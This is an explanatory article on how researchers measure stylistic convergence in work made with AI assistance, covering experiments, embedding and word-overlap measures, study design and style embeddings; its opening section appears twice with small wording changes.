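# Measuring stylistic convergence in human work produced with AI assistance

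## What stylistic convergence is and why it is measured

Stylistic convergence means that works by different people become more similar in wording, syntax, structure, visual manner or sound. Recent research on it mostly concerns people who write, design or compose with help from artificial intelligence (AI). Many people now use the same few AI systems, so a pattern typical of one system can appear in the work of people who have never met.

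Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. Some of the writers could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, a text-generating system made by OpenAI, but they had to write the story themselves and could not paste the idea in. Six hundred other people then rated the stories, and on average they found those by writers with access to AI ideas more novel and more enjoyable. But when Doshi and Hauser compared the stories with each other by computer, the stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more alike. A reader could not have noticed this similarity from a single story, because it only shows up when stories are compared.

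The main reason to measure stylistic convergence is that it is hard to notice from the one story a writer sees or the few a reader sees. It is easier to notice in some media. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a paper about people who build websites by describing them to an AI, points out that viewers spot two similar websites faster than readers spot two essays with similar arguments.

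## What stylistic convergence is and why it is measured

Stylistic convergence occurs when works by different people become more alike in wording, syntax, structure, visual manner or sound. Most recent research on it concerns people who write, design or compose with help from artificial intelligence (AI). Many people now use the same few AI systems, so a pattern common in one system's output can appear in the work of people who have never met.

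In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a story of exactly eight sentences about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. Some of the writers could press a button to receive a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, a text-generating system made by OpenAI, but they could not paste the idea into their story. Six hundred other people then rated the stories, and on average they found those by writers with access to AI ideas more novel and more enjoyable. But when Doshi and Hauser compared the stories by computer, those writers' stories were also more alike. A reader of any single story could not have noticed this, because the similarity appears only when stories are compared.

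The main reason to measure stylistic convergence is that it is hard to notice from the one story a writer sees or the few a reader sees. It is harder to notice in some media than in others. *One Tool, One Taste* (2026), a paper about building software by describing it to an AI, points out that people notice two similar websites faster than two essays with similar arguments.

### The basic terms

A creator is a person who makes a work, with or without AI. An AI-assisted work is one that a person makes with some contribution from an AI system. Convergence is a rise in similarity among works by different creators. Many researchers call it homogenization, which *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) defines as reduced diversity across users' outputs. Spread is how far apart the works in a collection lie on a chosen measure, and it falls when works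 converge.

Convergence is a rise in similarity beyond what a shared theme already produces. Stories about the open seas will resemble each other whoever writes them, because most of them include a boat. Doshi and Hauser could detect convergence only because they also had a group of writers who worked without AI.

### Style and content

Stylistic convergence concerns how a work says or shows something, while content convergence concerns its ideas, themes, plot or subject. *Does It Capture STEL* (2021), which presents a test for computer measures of style, also distinguishes "how" from "what". Its simplest examples of style are small choices such as whether a writer uses contractions.

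Researchers differ on whether "homogenization" refers to style, content or both. Kumar and colleagues include claims, themes and examples along with phrasing. *Does generative AI make us think alike* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a review of earlier experiments, defines homogenization as reduced diversity of meanings, which is content. A finding about one kind of similarity does not carry over to the other, because two essays could make the same argument in different prose or opposite arguments in similar prose.

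Style is hard to separate from subject matter in practice, because the subject affects how people write about it. A sea story tends to have nautical words and perhaps a grander tone. *Same Author or Just Same Topic* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) describes the problem this causes for programs that learn style by judging whether two texts have the same author. Authors often return to the same topics, so a program can do well at the task by recognizing the topic while learning little about style.

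### Variety within one person's work and across people

If an assistant offers every user the same ten plots, each user may have more plots to choose from than they would have thought of alone, but a thousand users still have only those ten between them. Variety within one person's output can therefore hold steady or grow while variety across people shrinks.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) report an example of this in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. Their participants brainstormed with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". Each person's own ideas were about as similar to each other with either tool, but ideas from different people were more similar with ChatGPT. Comparing ideas only within each person would have missed this difference.

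### AI-only output and AI-assisted work

AI-only output is text, images or sound that no person shaped beyond the prompt, and it can be very repetitive. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked why stars might be vanishing from the night sky one by one. Three people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars of energy. Three answers from an AI system were a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing*, had AI systems plan, draft and revise stories with no human involved. Two separate runs from one prompt both produced a story with a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

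Neither example shows that people who use AI write alike, because people cut things, argue with suggestions and change the ending. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, compared the first full drafts that an AI assistant gave to story writers with the stories the writers submitted. Many of the drafts shared an opening, "I woke up in...", but the submitted stories were noticeably more varied. AI-only output is still useful as an extreme case. As Nguyen and colleagues observe, if everyone used the same assistant and copied its answer, the spread of the population's work would be the spread of the assistant's output. Measuring how far real users are from that extreme requires their finished work.

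### How a language model produces text

Most AI writing assistants run on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that could come next in a text. Developers train the model by adjusting it until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing well. To produce a sentence, the model draws one word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* describes this as predicting, word by word, what is likely to come next. Two people who type the same request therefore draw from the same probabilities. They will usually get different sentences by chance, but probable words and plots will keep coming up for both.

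A language model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answer people prefer. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write essays with a base model, GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. They studied the two models separately because earlier research had found that such tuning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer continuations. If that is right, some of the sameness in AI-assisted work could come from post-training.

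Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next word has an 80 percent chance of being "ship" and a 20 percent chance of being "raft". At 0.5 the split becomes about 94 to 6, and at 2 it is about 67 to 33. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied up to a point, but the output quickly turns to gibberish, according to a Neuroscience News report on a study in *PNAS Nexus*. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, while Padmakumar and He chose 0.9 so that a low temperature would not itself reduce diversity.

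### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare hundreds of works, researchers usually turn each one into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, image or recording so that related items get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose two numbers describe each story, the first for how much it concerns the sea and the second for how ornate its prose is. Each story can then be drawn as an arrow on a graph. The cosine similarity of two stories is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their arrows' lengths. For stories A and C in the table, the sum is 4 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 16 and the product of the lengths is 5 × 4 = 20, so the similarity is 16 / 20 = 0.8.

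| Story | Sea | Ornate prose | Cosine similarity with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

Story B has twice as much of everything as Story A but still scores 1, because the score depends only on direction. Story C keeps A's subject, the sea, without the ornate prose, and Story D keeps the ornate prose but changes the subject. Both score below 1, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether style or content changed.

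Real embeddings have the same weakness, but it is harder to see because they contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a label like "sea". Jo and Raghavan think embeddings capture a mixture of meaning and style, and they use a set of measures because no single one has become standard. A rise in average cosine similarity is good evidence that works have become more alike in some way, but more work is needed to show that they have become more alike in style.

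A similarity score also means little until researchers compare it with another calculated in the same way. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers without AI had an average similarity of about 0.83 to AI ideas on the same topic, which those writers had never seen. Li and colleagues used a different embedding model, and their human-only stories had an average similarity of about 0.47 to others from the same prompt. The lower score doesn't show that the second group of writers was more imaginative, because the two scores were calculated differently.

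### Why the question belongs to economics

A publisher or client pays a creator for the quality of a work, but much of the benefit of variety goes to other people, such as readers who want something different, buyers comparing designs, and later creators looking for material to build on. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) makes a similar point about whole populations, crediting creative diversity with driving cultural innovation and scientific discovery. Economists call such effects on people outside a transaction externalities, and a creator who adopts a better tool has little reason to consider its effect on variety.

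*One Tool, One Taste* connects the problem to algorithmic monoculture, Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) idea that when many independent actors adopt the same algorithm because it serves each of them better, the overall result can get worse. But some people have a private incentive to be different. Jo and Raghavan give the example of college applicants, who have to stand out from a competitive pool.

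### How an assistant could pull creators together

The simplest possible explanation for convergence is that everyone receives the same suggestions. Knowledge at Wharton quotes the researcher Lennart Meincke as saying that ideas from brainstorming with chatbots "all come from the same underlying distribution." On this account, creators' work can converge without any change in how they work, because they all take good ideas from the same source.

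Anchoring concerns how creators use a suggestion once they have it. Doshi and Hauser suggest that an AI idea could either lead a writer to many storylines or tie the writer to one starting point. Anderson and colleagues add that, early on, a language model offers ideas that seem complete, when a rougher hint might have left more room. Anchoring would make people's work alike only if they anchored on similar suggestions, and similar suggestions would cause less convergence if people moved further from them.

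AI editing could make works more alike even when people drafted them alone and began with nothing in common, because the assistant may nudge every draft towards the same register (level and tone of language). *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites a warning by Comas-Forgas and colleagues that AI is pushing scholarly language towards a polished, generic register.

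These mechanisms should leave different traces. Shared suggestions and anchoring would show up first in plots and arguments, although a borrowed idea may bring some of its phrasing along. Editing would show up mainly in the sentences. An experiment like Doshi and Hauser's, which gave writers an idea and then left them to write, provides a good deal of evidence about anchoring but none about what happens when the assistant also edits the text.

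## Setting up the comparison

Much of what a study of convergence can show depends on choices researchers make before participants start work: who takes part, what they make, whose work serves as the comparison, which AI system to provide, and when in the process to provide it.

### Creators, task, comparison group, model and stage

Creators whose work is already similar have less variety to lose. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. They measured each metaphor's cosine similarity to the average embedding of all the others in its group (centroid similarity). Without AI, the average was 0.421 for native speakers and 0.398 for non-native speakers, so the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied. When an AI system supplied ideas, the averages rose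 to 0.457 and 0.451. The non-native speakers seem to have lost more variety, although the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

The task determines how much people's work can differ. Jo and Raghavan ran one experiment with a story of 250 to 350 words and another with a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, whose features they supplied. The AI-assisted stories had about as much overlap in wording as the unassisted ones, but the AI-assisted pitches had more. Jo and Raghavan attribute this to the tighter limits on the pitch. Researchers can usually detect a prompt that is too narrow by high similarity in the group without AI, since any two pitches for the same camera will mention its zoom.

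The comparison group usually gets no help. Anderson and colleagues instead compared ChatGPT with the Oblique Strategies cards. This tests whether ChatGPT makes ideas more alike than another creative aid does, but it doesn't show how either group would compare with people who had no aid.

No single model can represent AI in general. Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with InstructGPT were more alike than unassisted essays, but found no such effect for GPT-3. If they had tested only one of these models, their conclusion about AI would have depended on which one they chose. Kumar and colleagues guarded against this by randomly giving each writer in their single-assistant group either Claude or ChatGPT. An experiment in which everyone uses the same model also resembles a market with only one AI company.

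The results also depend on when people use AI and which part of the work researchers compare. Some of Dong and Yakura's participants thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. Their metaphors were about as varied as those of people without AI. But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, this group's work was clearly more alike, because the AI-polished wording had moved towards a common style.

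### Why random assignment is needed

Suppose researchers collected a thousand stories and compared those by people who had used AI with the rest. The AI users might have been busier, less confident or less interested in the task, and any of these could make their stories more conventional. If researchers instead assign AI access at random, the two groups will be similar on average before they start, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. A later difference too large to be explained by chance is then evidence of AI's effect.

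Researchers lose this protection if they regroup people by what they did afterwards. Jo and Raghavan split their AI group by how much AI text each person kept. In the story experiment, people who kept little wrote stories about as varied as those by people without AI, while people who kept a lot wrote stories that were much more alike. Someone with a strong idea for a story may reject the AI's text and would have written something unusual anyway, so this difference doesn't show that keeping less AI text restores variety. Jo and Raghavan therefore treat the comparison as purely descriptive.

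### Being offered AI and using it

People given an AI assistant do not always use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, gave some staff an assistant and let them decide in each chat whether to use its suggestions. Staff who were newer or had lower customer ratings tended to use it more. A comparison of heavy users with the control group would therefore have been between weaker staff and average staff.

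It is safest to compare everyone who was offered AI with everyone who was not. The difference, called the intention-to-treat effect, keeps the benefit of random assignment, but *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that people who ignore the tool dilute the effect. To estimate the effect of use, researchers can divide the effect of the offer by the share of people who used AI when offered it, provided that the offer did not affect those who didn't use AI and nobody in the control group used it. If offering AI raises the average story rating by 0.2 points and half the writers offered it use it, the effect among those who used it is 0.4 points.

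This division can go wrong for similarity, because similarity belongs to pairs of works. If a share *p* of a large group uses AI, the average similarity of the group is:

*p*² × (similarity when both use AI) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (similarity when one does) + (1 − *p*)² × (similarity when neither does)

Suppose pairs of assisted stories have an average similarity of 0.50 and all other pairs average 0.40. If everyone uses AI, the group average is 0.50. If half do, only about a quarter of the pairs are both assisted, and the average is 0.425. Dividing the rise of 0.025 by the proportion who used AI, one half, gives an estimated effect of 0.05, but the true effect of everyone using AI is 0.10. The error is smaller if assisted stories also resemble unassisted ones more closely, but low take-up can still lead to a large underestimate of convergence.

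Doshi and Hauser let their writers choose whether to request an idea. Jo and Raghavan required everyone in the AI group to use the assistant at least once, so being offered the assistant came closer to using it, although people could still ignore its text.

### Why AI-only output cannot stand in for assisted work

Generating a thousand essays is much cheaper than recruiting a thousand writers, and some of the best-known evidence on convergence compares human work with AI-only output. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays in three studies. They measured the diversity growth rate, or how much each additional essay adds to the variety of a collection. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, the human essays added about two to eight times more variety than GPT-4's essays. The gap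 widened as the collections grew, and it persisted when the researchers changed the prompts and the model's settings.

An early analysis by the same group shows how the measure works. Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, took 200 essays at random from an archive of about 50,000 and compared them with 200 by GPT-4. They scored the range of meanings in each text. Single essays had similar averages, 829.9 for people and 826.9 for GPT-4. They then repeatedly drew sets of up to 34 essays and recorded how far the score of a set rose above that of a single essay. For a set of *n* essays, the curves that fitted best were:

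- human essays: 3.00 + 0.59 × ln(*n*)
- GPT-4 essays: 0.54 + 0.04 × ln(*n*)

At 34 essays, the rise is about 5.1 for people and 0.7 for GPT-4. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 repeats itself across essays.

Essays written by GPT-4 alone are weak evidence about applicants who use GPT-4, because no applicant worked on them. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, the AI's first full drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another, on embedding measures, than the works people submitted. Dong and Yakura had three models write metaphors while playing characters based on the study's participants. Each of these AI-only collections was less varied than every human collection, including the one by people who had received AI ideas. A researcher who substituted AI-only output for AI-assisted work would have greatly overestimated the convergence.

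### Control groups that use AI in secret

Online participants can open a chatbot in another window, and estimates of how many do so vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on two sites that offer paid research tasks, and suspected AI use by under 10 percent of participants on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and found AI help in 1 percent of 712,930 submissions.

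That figure is less reassuring for a writing experiment than for Prolific as a whole. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more likely in longer tasks, and they could not see whether people had used other chatbots. The researchers also paid participants who broke the rules in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a decision on payment had been made.

Xu and Malkin report that secret AI use shows up as pasted text and as longer, more detailed answers. Preventing it is better than detecting it. Jo and Raghavan's website blocked tab switching and pasting from outside, and they discarded sessions with suspiciously few typing pauses and corrections. Asking participants not to use AI may also help, since Xu and Malkin found no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked.

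If some of the control group use AI, their work will tend to resemble the AI group's, and the study will probably understate convergence. Removing works suspected of AI use can cause the opposite error. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 31.8 percent of those who had noticed AI-written responses named high similarity between workers' responses as a sign. Researchers studying convergence cannot use that sign to filter the control group, because deleting similar works would create the difference they are looking for.

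### Dropouts and bots

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but some people drop out. If those who find writing hard are more likely to give up without AI, the control group will end up with more people who find it easy. Readers should check what share of each group finished. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) lost about a third of the 1,795 participants in their experiment on a business task, but the two groups finished at similar rates, 64 percent with AI and 66 percent without. Similar rates are a good sign, though different kinds of people could still have left each group.

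Losing many participants also raises doubts about whether they were all human. Kumar and colleagues excluded about two-fifths of the participants they recruited for their writing experiment, and suspected bots. But Sehgal and colleagues cite research that found fully automated respondents make up no more than 1 percent of the total on most platforms, so many of those excluded may have been careless humans.

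METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that more software developers were declining to join its experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Those who do join may be the ones who rely on AI least, and random assignment cannot correct for this because it includes only people who agreed to take part.

### Unequal length, time and order

AI often makes works longer, and length can affect a similarity score. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied an AI writing tool on the petition website Change.org. Access to the tool raised the average similarity of petitions by 23 percent and their median length by 49 percent. Some of the added similarity may come from the added length, because a longer petition has more room for the background and appeals that petitions tend to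 share. Word limits avoid this problem, as does comparing passages of equal length. Time limits similarly help control for differences in time spent, since people who finish early with AI have had less time to think of something different.

A fixed order of tasks causes another problem. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which everyone wrote without AI on the first day and with it on the second, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change between days. Randomizing the order balances practice and fatigue, but it doesn't help if AI continues to influence people after they stop using it. Researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they had preliminary evidence of such an effect. Giving each person only one condition avoids both problems but requires more people.

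### Comparisons outside experiments

Field studies examine works that people made for their own reasons. Researchers usually cannot decide who gets AI in these studies, so they have to rely on an assumption instead of random assignment.

The simplest design compares works from before and after the release of an AI system. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues did this with the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants, using the 2022 release of ChatGPT as the dividing line. The design assumes that nothing else changed the essays at the same time, such as new essay questions or a different mix of applicants. The researchers therefore also ran three controlled experiments. According to the newspaper To Vima, students in these experiments had AI revise essays from before 2022 or write new ones, and both the revised and the new essays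 showed the same pattern as those from after the release.

Another design compares adopters with non-adopters, who may have been different all along. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters on an online job platform, workers with access to an AI writing tool were much more active on the platform than those without. The study therefore compares how each group's letters changed over time, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. This method is called difference-in-differences:

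effect = (change in the group with AI) − (change in the group without AI)

Comparing changes in a group with AI and a group without it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Corpus and colleagues could check this unusually well, because Change.org gave its tool to the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived. Average similarity then rose by 0.056 more in the countries with the tool, from a starting level of 0.240. This is the effect of having access to the tool rather than using it, although Corpus and colleagues estimate that over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated. They also had to assume that people in all four countries used outside chatbots to a similar extent.

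A ban or an outage reverses the comparison by taking AI away. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to examine software developers' work. Researchers who used a ban to study style would have to assume that most people obeyed it and that their writing soon returned to what it would have been without AI. If habits from AI persist, the works will still look alike during the ban, and researchers will underestimate AI's effect.

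AI writing habits can also spread to people who never use AI. Xu and Malkin cite a finding by Yakura and colleagues that people have become more likely to use words that language models use disproportionately, such as "delve". If both AI users and non-users pick up such words, a difference-in-differences study will miss that part of the convergence.

### A checklist for judging a study

- Did chance decide who got AI? If not, what has to be true for the groups to be comparable?
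- Did people shape the works, or are they AI-only output?
- Is the reported effect that of being offered AI or of using it, and how many people used it?
- What stopped the control group from using AI?
- What share of each group finished, and why did the researchers exclude people?
- Did both groups have the same prompt, word limit and time?
- Did everyone do the tasks in the same order?
- Which models did people use, and at what stage of the work?

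## Choosing which features of a work to compare

A study can detect convergence only in the features it measures. Suppose a hundred consultants start laying out their reports as bulleted lists under the same headings, but keep their own opinions and vocabulary. A reader would notice the change at a glance, but a researcher who compared only vocabulary would miss it.

### Words and vocabulary

The simplest comparisons count shared words. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. "The old ship sank at dawn" and "The ship sank before dawn" share only one run of two or more words, "ship sank", but "the ship sank dawn" appears in order in both. That sequence has four words and the sentences have six and five,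 so ROUGE-L is 2 × 4 / (6 + 5), or about 0.73.

Word overlap is an imperfect guide to both style and content. "The ship sank at dawn" and "At first light the old vessel went down" tell the same story but would score low because they share few words. Two writers with very different styles could score fairly high because both keep naming the same ship.

Vocabulary measures describe each text separately. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "the sea was the sea" scores 3/5, or 0.6. Word-frequency measures average how common a text's words are in everyday language, where "ship" is common and "brigantine" is rare. Two texts can get the same score on either measure without sharing any words.

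For measures like these, convergence means that creators' scores move closer together, whether or not the average changes. If an assistant raised every writer's type-token ratio by 0.1, the average would rise but the scores would be as far apart as before.

Length also affects many of these scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) measures repetition by how much a collection shrinks when a computer compresses it, since repetitive text compresses well. A collection of news articles shrank by a factor of 2.6, but the first three sentences of the same articles shrank by a factor of only 2.4, because there was less text in which to repeat anything.

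### Grammar, layout and tone

A program can compare grammar by labeling each word with its part of speech. "The old ship sank" and "A young king wept" share no words, but both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun and a verb. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared human news writing with summaries by six language models, a score based on compressing these sequences of labels revealed more differences than any other score it tried.

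Function words are the small words, such as "the", "of" and "but", that hold sentences together. "The captain's ship" and "the ship of the captain" mean the same thing, but the second adds an "of" and a second "the". Writers need function words whatever their subject, so these words are a fairly good measure of style.

Sentence rhythm is also easy to measure. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) uses both average sentence length and how much the lengths vary. Sentences of 4, 20 and 6 words have the same average length as three sentences of 10 words, but they would sound quite different read aloud.

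Structural measures cover length, paragraphs, headings and lists. Three recommendations mean the same thing in a paragraph as in a bulleted list, but the structure differs.

Readability formulas combine several features into one score. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Doubling the average sentence from 10 words to 20 raises a text's Flesch-Kincaid score by 3.9 grades if the words stay the same length. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* cites work by Sourati and colleagues, who also tracked writing complexity, using 880,000 texts.

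Other programs estimate how much joy, grief or anger a text expresses. Two eulogies could give the same facts about a life but differ in how mournful or grateful they sound. Emotion is harder to separate from a text's subject than function words are, though, because writers usually describe sad events with sad words.

### Key points and whole-text embeddings

To compare ideas separately from wording, researchers can label the main points of each work and compare the labels. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, did this with 750 answers from language models asked for a metaphor about time. A separate model labeled what each answer compared time to, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. This kind of result is easy to check because anyone can read the metaphors and dispute the labels. But it doesn't measure style,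 since "Time is a river" and "Like a river, time carries off all we love" get the same label.

Whole-text embeddings are popular partly because they need no labels, but their scores are harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, which an earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of a high score can therefore come from the shared prompt, but the earlier study's own pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the prompt does not explain all of the similarity.

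Embeddings also reflect some style, as Jo and Raghavan suspected. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of gaps in writing scores between social backgrounds, used both embeddings and separate style measures to predict the scores. It found that the embeddings and style measures contained largely the same information.

### Checking the measures against human judgment

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how well 25 measures match people's own sense of similarity. They sorted the measures into five dimensions:

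| Dimension | Number of measures | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4 | Whole-text embeddings, sentence-level matching, BLEU, ROUGE-L |
| Lexical | 2 | Vocabulary richness, word frequency |
| Syntactic | 4 | Parts of speech, grammatical relations, function words |
| Structural | 5 | Length, paragraphs, headings, lists |
| Stylistic and presentational | 10 | Readability, concreteness, emotion, punctuation, stock openings and closings, bold and italics |

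The researchers took 90 pairs of answers from language models, each pair answering the same question, and edited some of them to add variation in form. Three people rated each pair's overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later they rated the same pairs again, separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written).

One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. The first was long and had headings, while the second was short, had no headings, and gave a contradictory definition. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but on average people gave them 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

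The table shows the correlation between some of the measures and the human ratings across all 90 pairs. A correlation of 1 means that a measure ranked the pairs exactly as people did, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning | Correlation with judged form |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text embedding | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
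| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.260 |
| Length | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Whether the answers use lists | 0.161 | 0.590 |

The embedding's correlation with form (0.140) was not statistically significant. Unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain this, because raters agreed with each other considerably more about form than about meaning.

Sentence-level matching pairs each sentence in one text with the most similar sentence in the other and averages the similarity scores. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. Qiu and colleagues used the same embedding model for this as for whole texts, so any improvement came from comparing smaller pieces. The size of that improvement is uncertain because they had only 90 pairs.

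Form also affected how similar the answers seemed overall. Among pairs with equally similar meanings, those with more similar form tended to be rated more similar overall (a correlation of 0.326).

The strong result for lists probably doesn't apply to most creative writing. Chatbots often use lists, and the researchers deliberately varied features such as bullet points and headings in their edits. Novelists rarely use bullet points or headings, so people comparing two stories would have to judge form by other features.

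### Putting different measures on one scale

To compare measures that have different scales, Qiu and colleagues devised a normalized index, N, which they calculated for 18 language models. For each measure they found the average distance between answers to the same prompt from one model, between answers to the same prompt from different models, and between answers drawn at random from all the prompts and models. Then:

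N = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

N is 1 when answers from different models are no further apart than answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers. For whole-text embeddings, the random distance was 0.895, the between-model distance 0.176 and the within-model distance 0.101:

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905

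The models were almost interchangeable when compared by embeddings, but their wording was much more distinctive, with an N of only 0.341 for BLEU. For stock openings such as "Great question", N was 0.115.

The index is better for ranking measures than for showing exactly how similar the models are, because it depends partly on how much each model repeats itself. Random pairs are also a less natural upper limit for features that hardly depend on the prompt, such as stock openings.

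AI produced all of these answers without human involvement, so the study is mainly useful here as evidence about ways to measure convergence. Researchers could calculate N for people by replacing models with creators, but they would need several works by each person from the same prompt to measure within-creator distance, and few experiments require this.

### Measuring style in text

Most studies that people cite as evidence of stylistic sameness measured meaning, or mostly meaning. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that researchers have applied embedding-based diversity measures primarily to meaning. Doshi and Hauser compared stories with general-purpose embeddings, and Moon and colleagues scored the range of meanings in essays. These two studies provide good evidence that the texts had similar content, but little evidence about whether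 the prose was similar.

Style embeddings, which developers usually train to recognize texts by the same author, are an alternative. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on tasks such as recognizing authors and distinguishing formal from informal writing. The best style embedding scored 50.8 out of 100. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the general-purpose model that Qiu and colleagues used for their main embedding measure, scored 34.7, slightly below the 36.5 for counting function words.

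No style embedding was best at everything. LUAR-CRUD was the best at finding other texts by the same author, but scored only 10.6 on tasks that required matching texts by style despite a decoy on the same topic. StyleDistance scored 44.2 on those tasks. If AI suggestions make people's plots more alike, an embedding that partly measures topic could show stylistic convergence even if nobody's prose had changed.

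StyleDistance isn't a pure measure of style either. Qiu and colleagues included it for reference, and it correlated with judged form at 0.509, far more strongly than the ordinary embedding did. But it also correlated with judged meaning at 0.415, almost the same as the ordinary embedding.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some alone and some by editing an AI draft to sound like themselves. Using a style embedding, they found that different people's edited texts were 1.42 standard deviations more alike in style than the texts they wrote alone.

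This is some of the most direct evidence of stylistic convergence. The researchers chose their embedding, a version of LUAR, because it was the best at identifying which participant wrote each unassisted text. Other researchers could easily copy this check. But Rivera Soto and colleagues' results suggest that LUAR also responds to content, so stock sentiments left over from the AI drafts may account for part of the increase.

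The participants didn't seem to notice the change. They thought their edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone, and their ratings correlated at only 0.244 with the embedding's measure of how closely a text matched their style. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have overlooked traces of the AI's style, or that the embedding reflected features they didn't care about.

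Human ratings are therefore a useful check on a measure, but they can't settle every disagreement, and they depend on the question raters are asked. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns that people tend to confuse the diversity of texts with their quality, and that it can be hard to separate variety of content from variety of wording. It is safer to ask raters about meaning and form separately, as Qiu and colleagues did.

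### Features of images

Images have the same problem. Given a watercolor of a harbor, a photograph of the same harbor and a watercolor of a cat, a measure of content should pair the two images of the harbor, and a measure of style should pair the two watercolors.

Simple measures compare colors, edges or textures. Many researchers instead use CLIP, an embedding model trained to match images with their captions. Captions usually describe what is in a picture, and *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that subject matter seemed to dominate CLIP's embeddings of art. In one case, CLIP placed a Post-Impressionist painting slightly closer to a description of academic art (similarity 0.171) than to one of Post-Impressionism (0.167). CLIP would probably match two pictures of harbors even if their styles differed.

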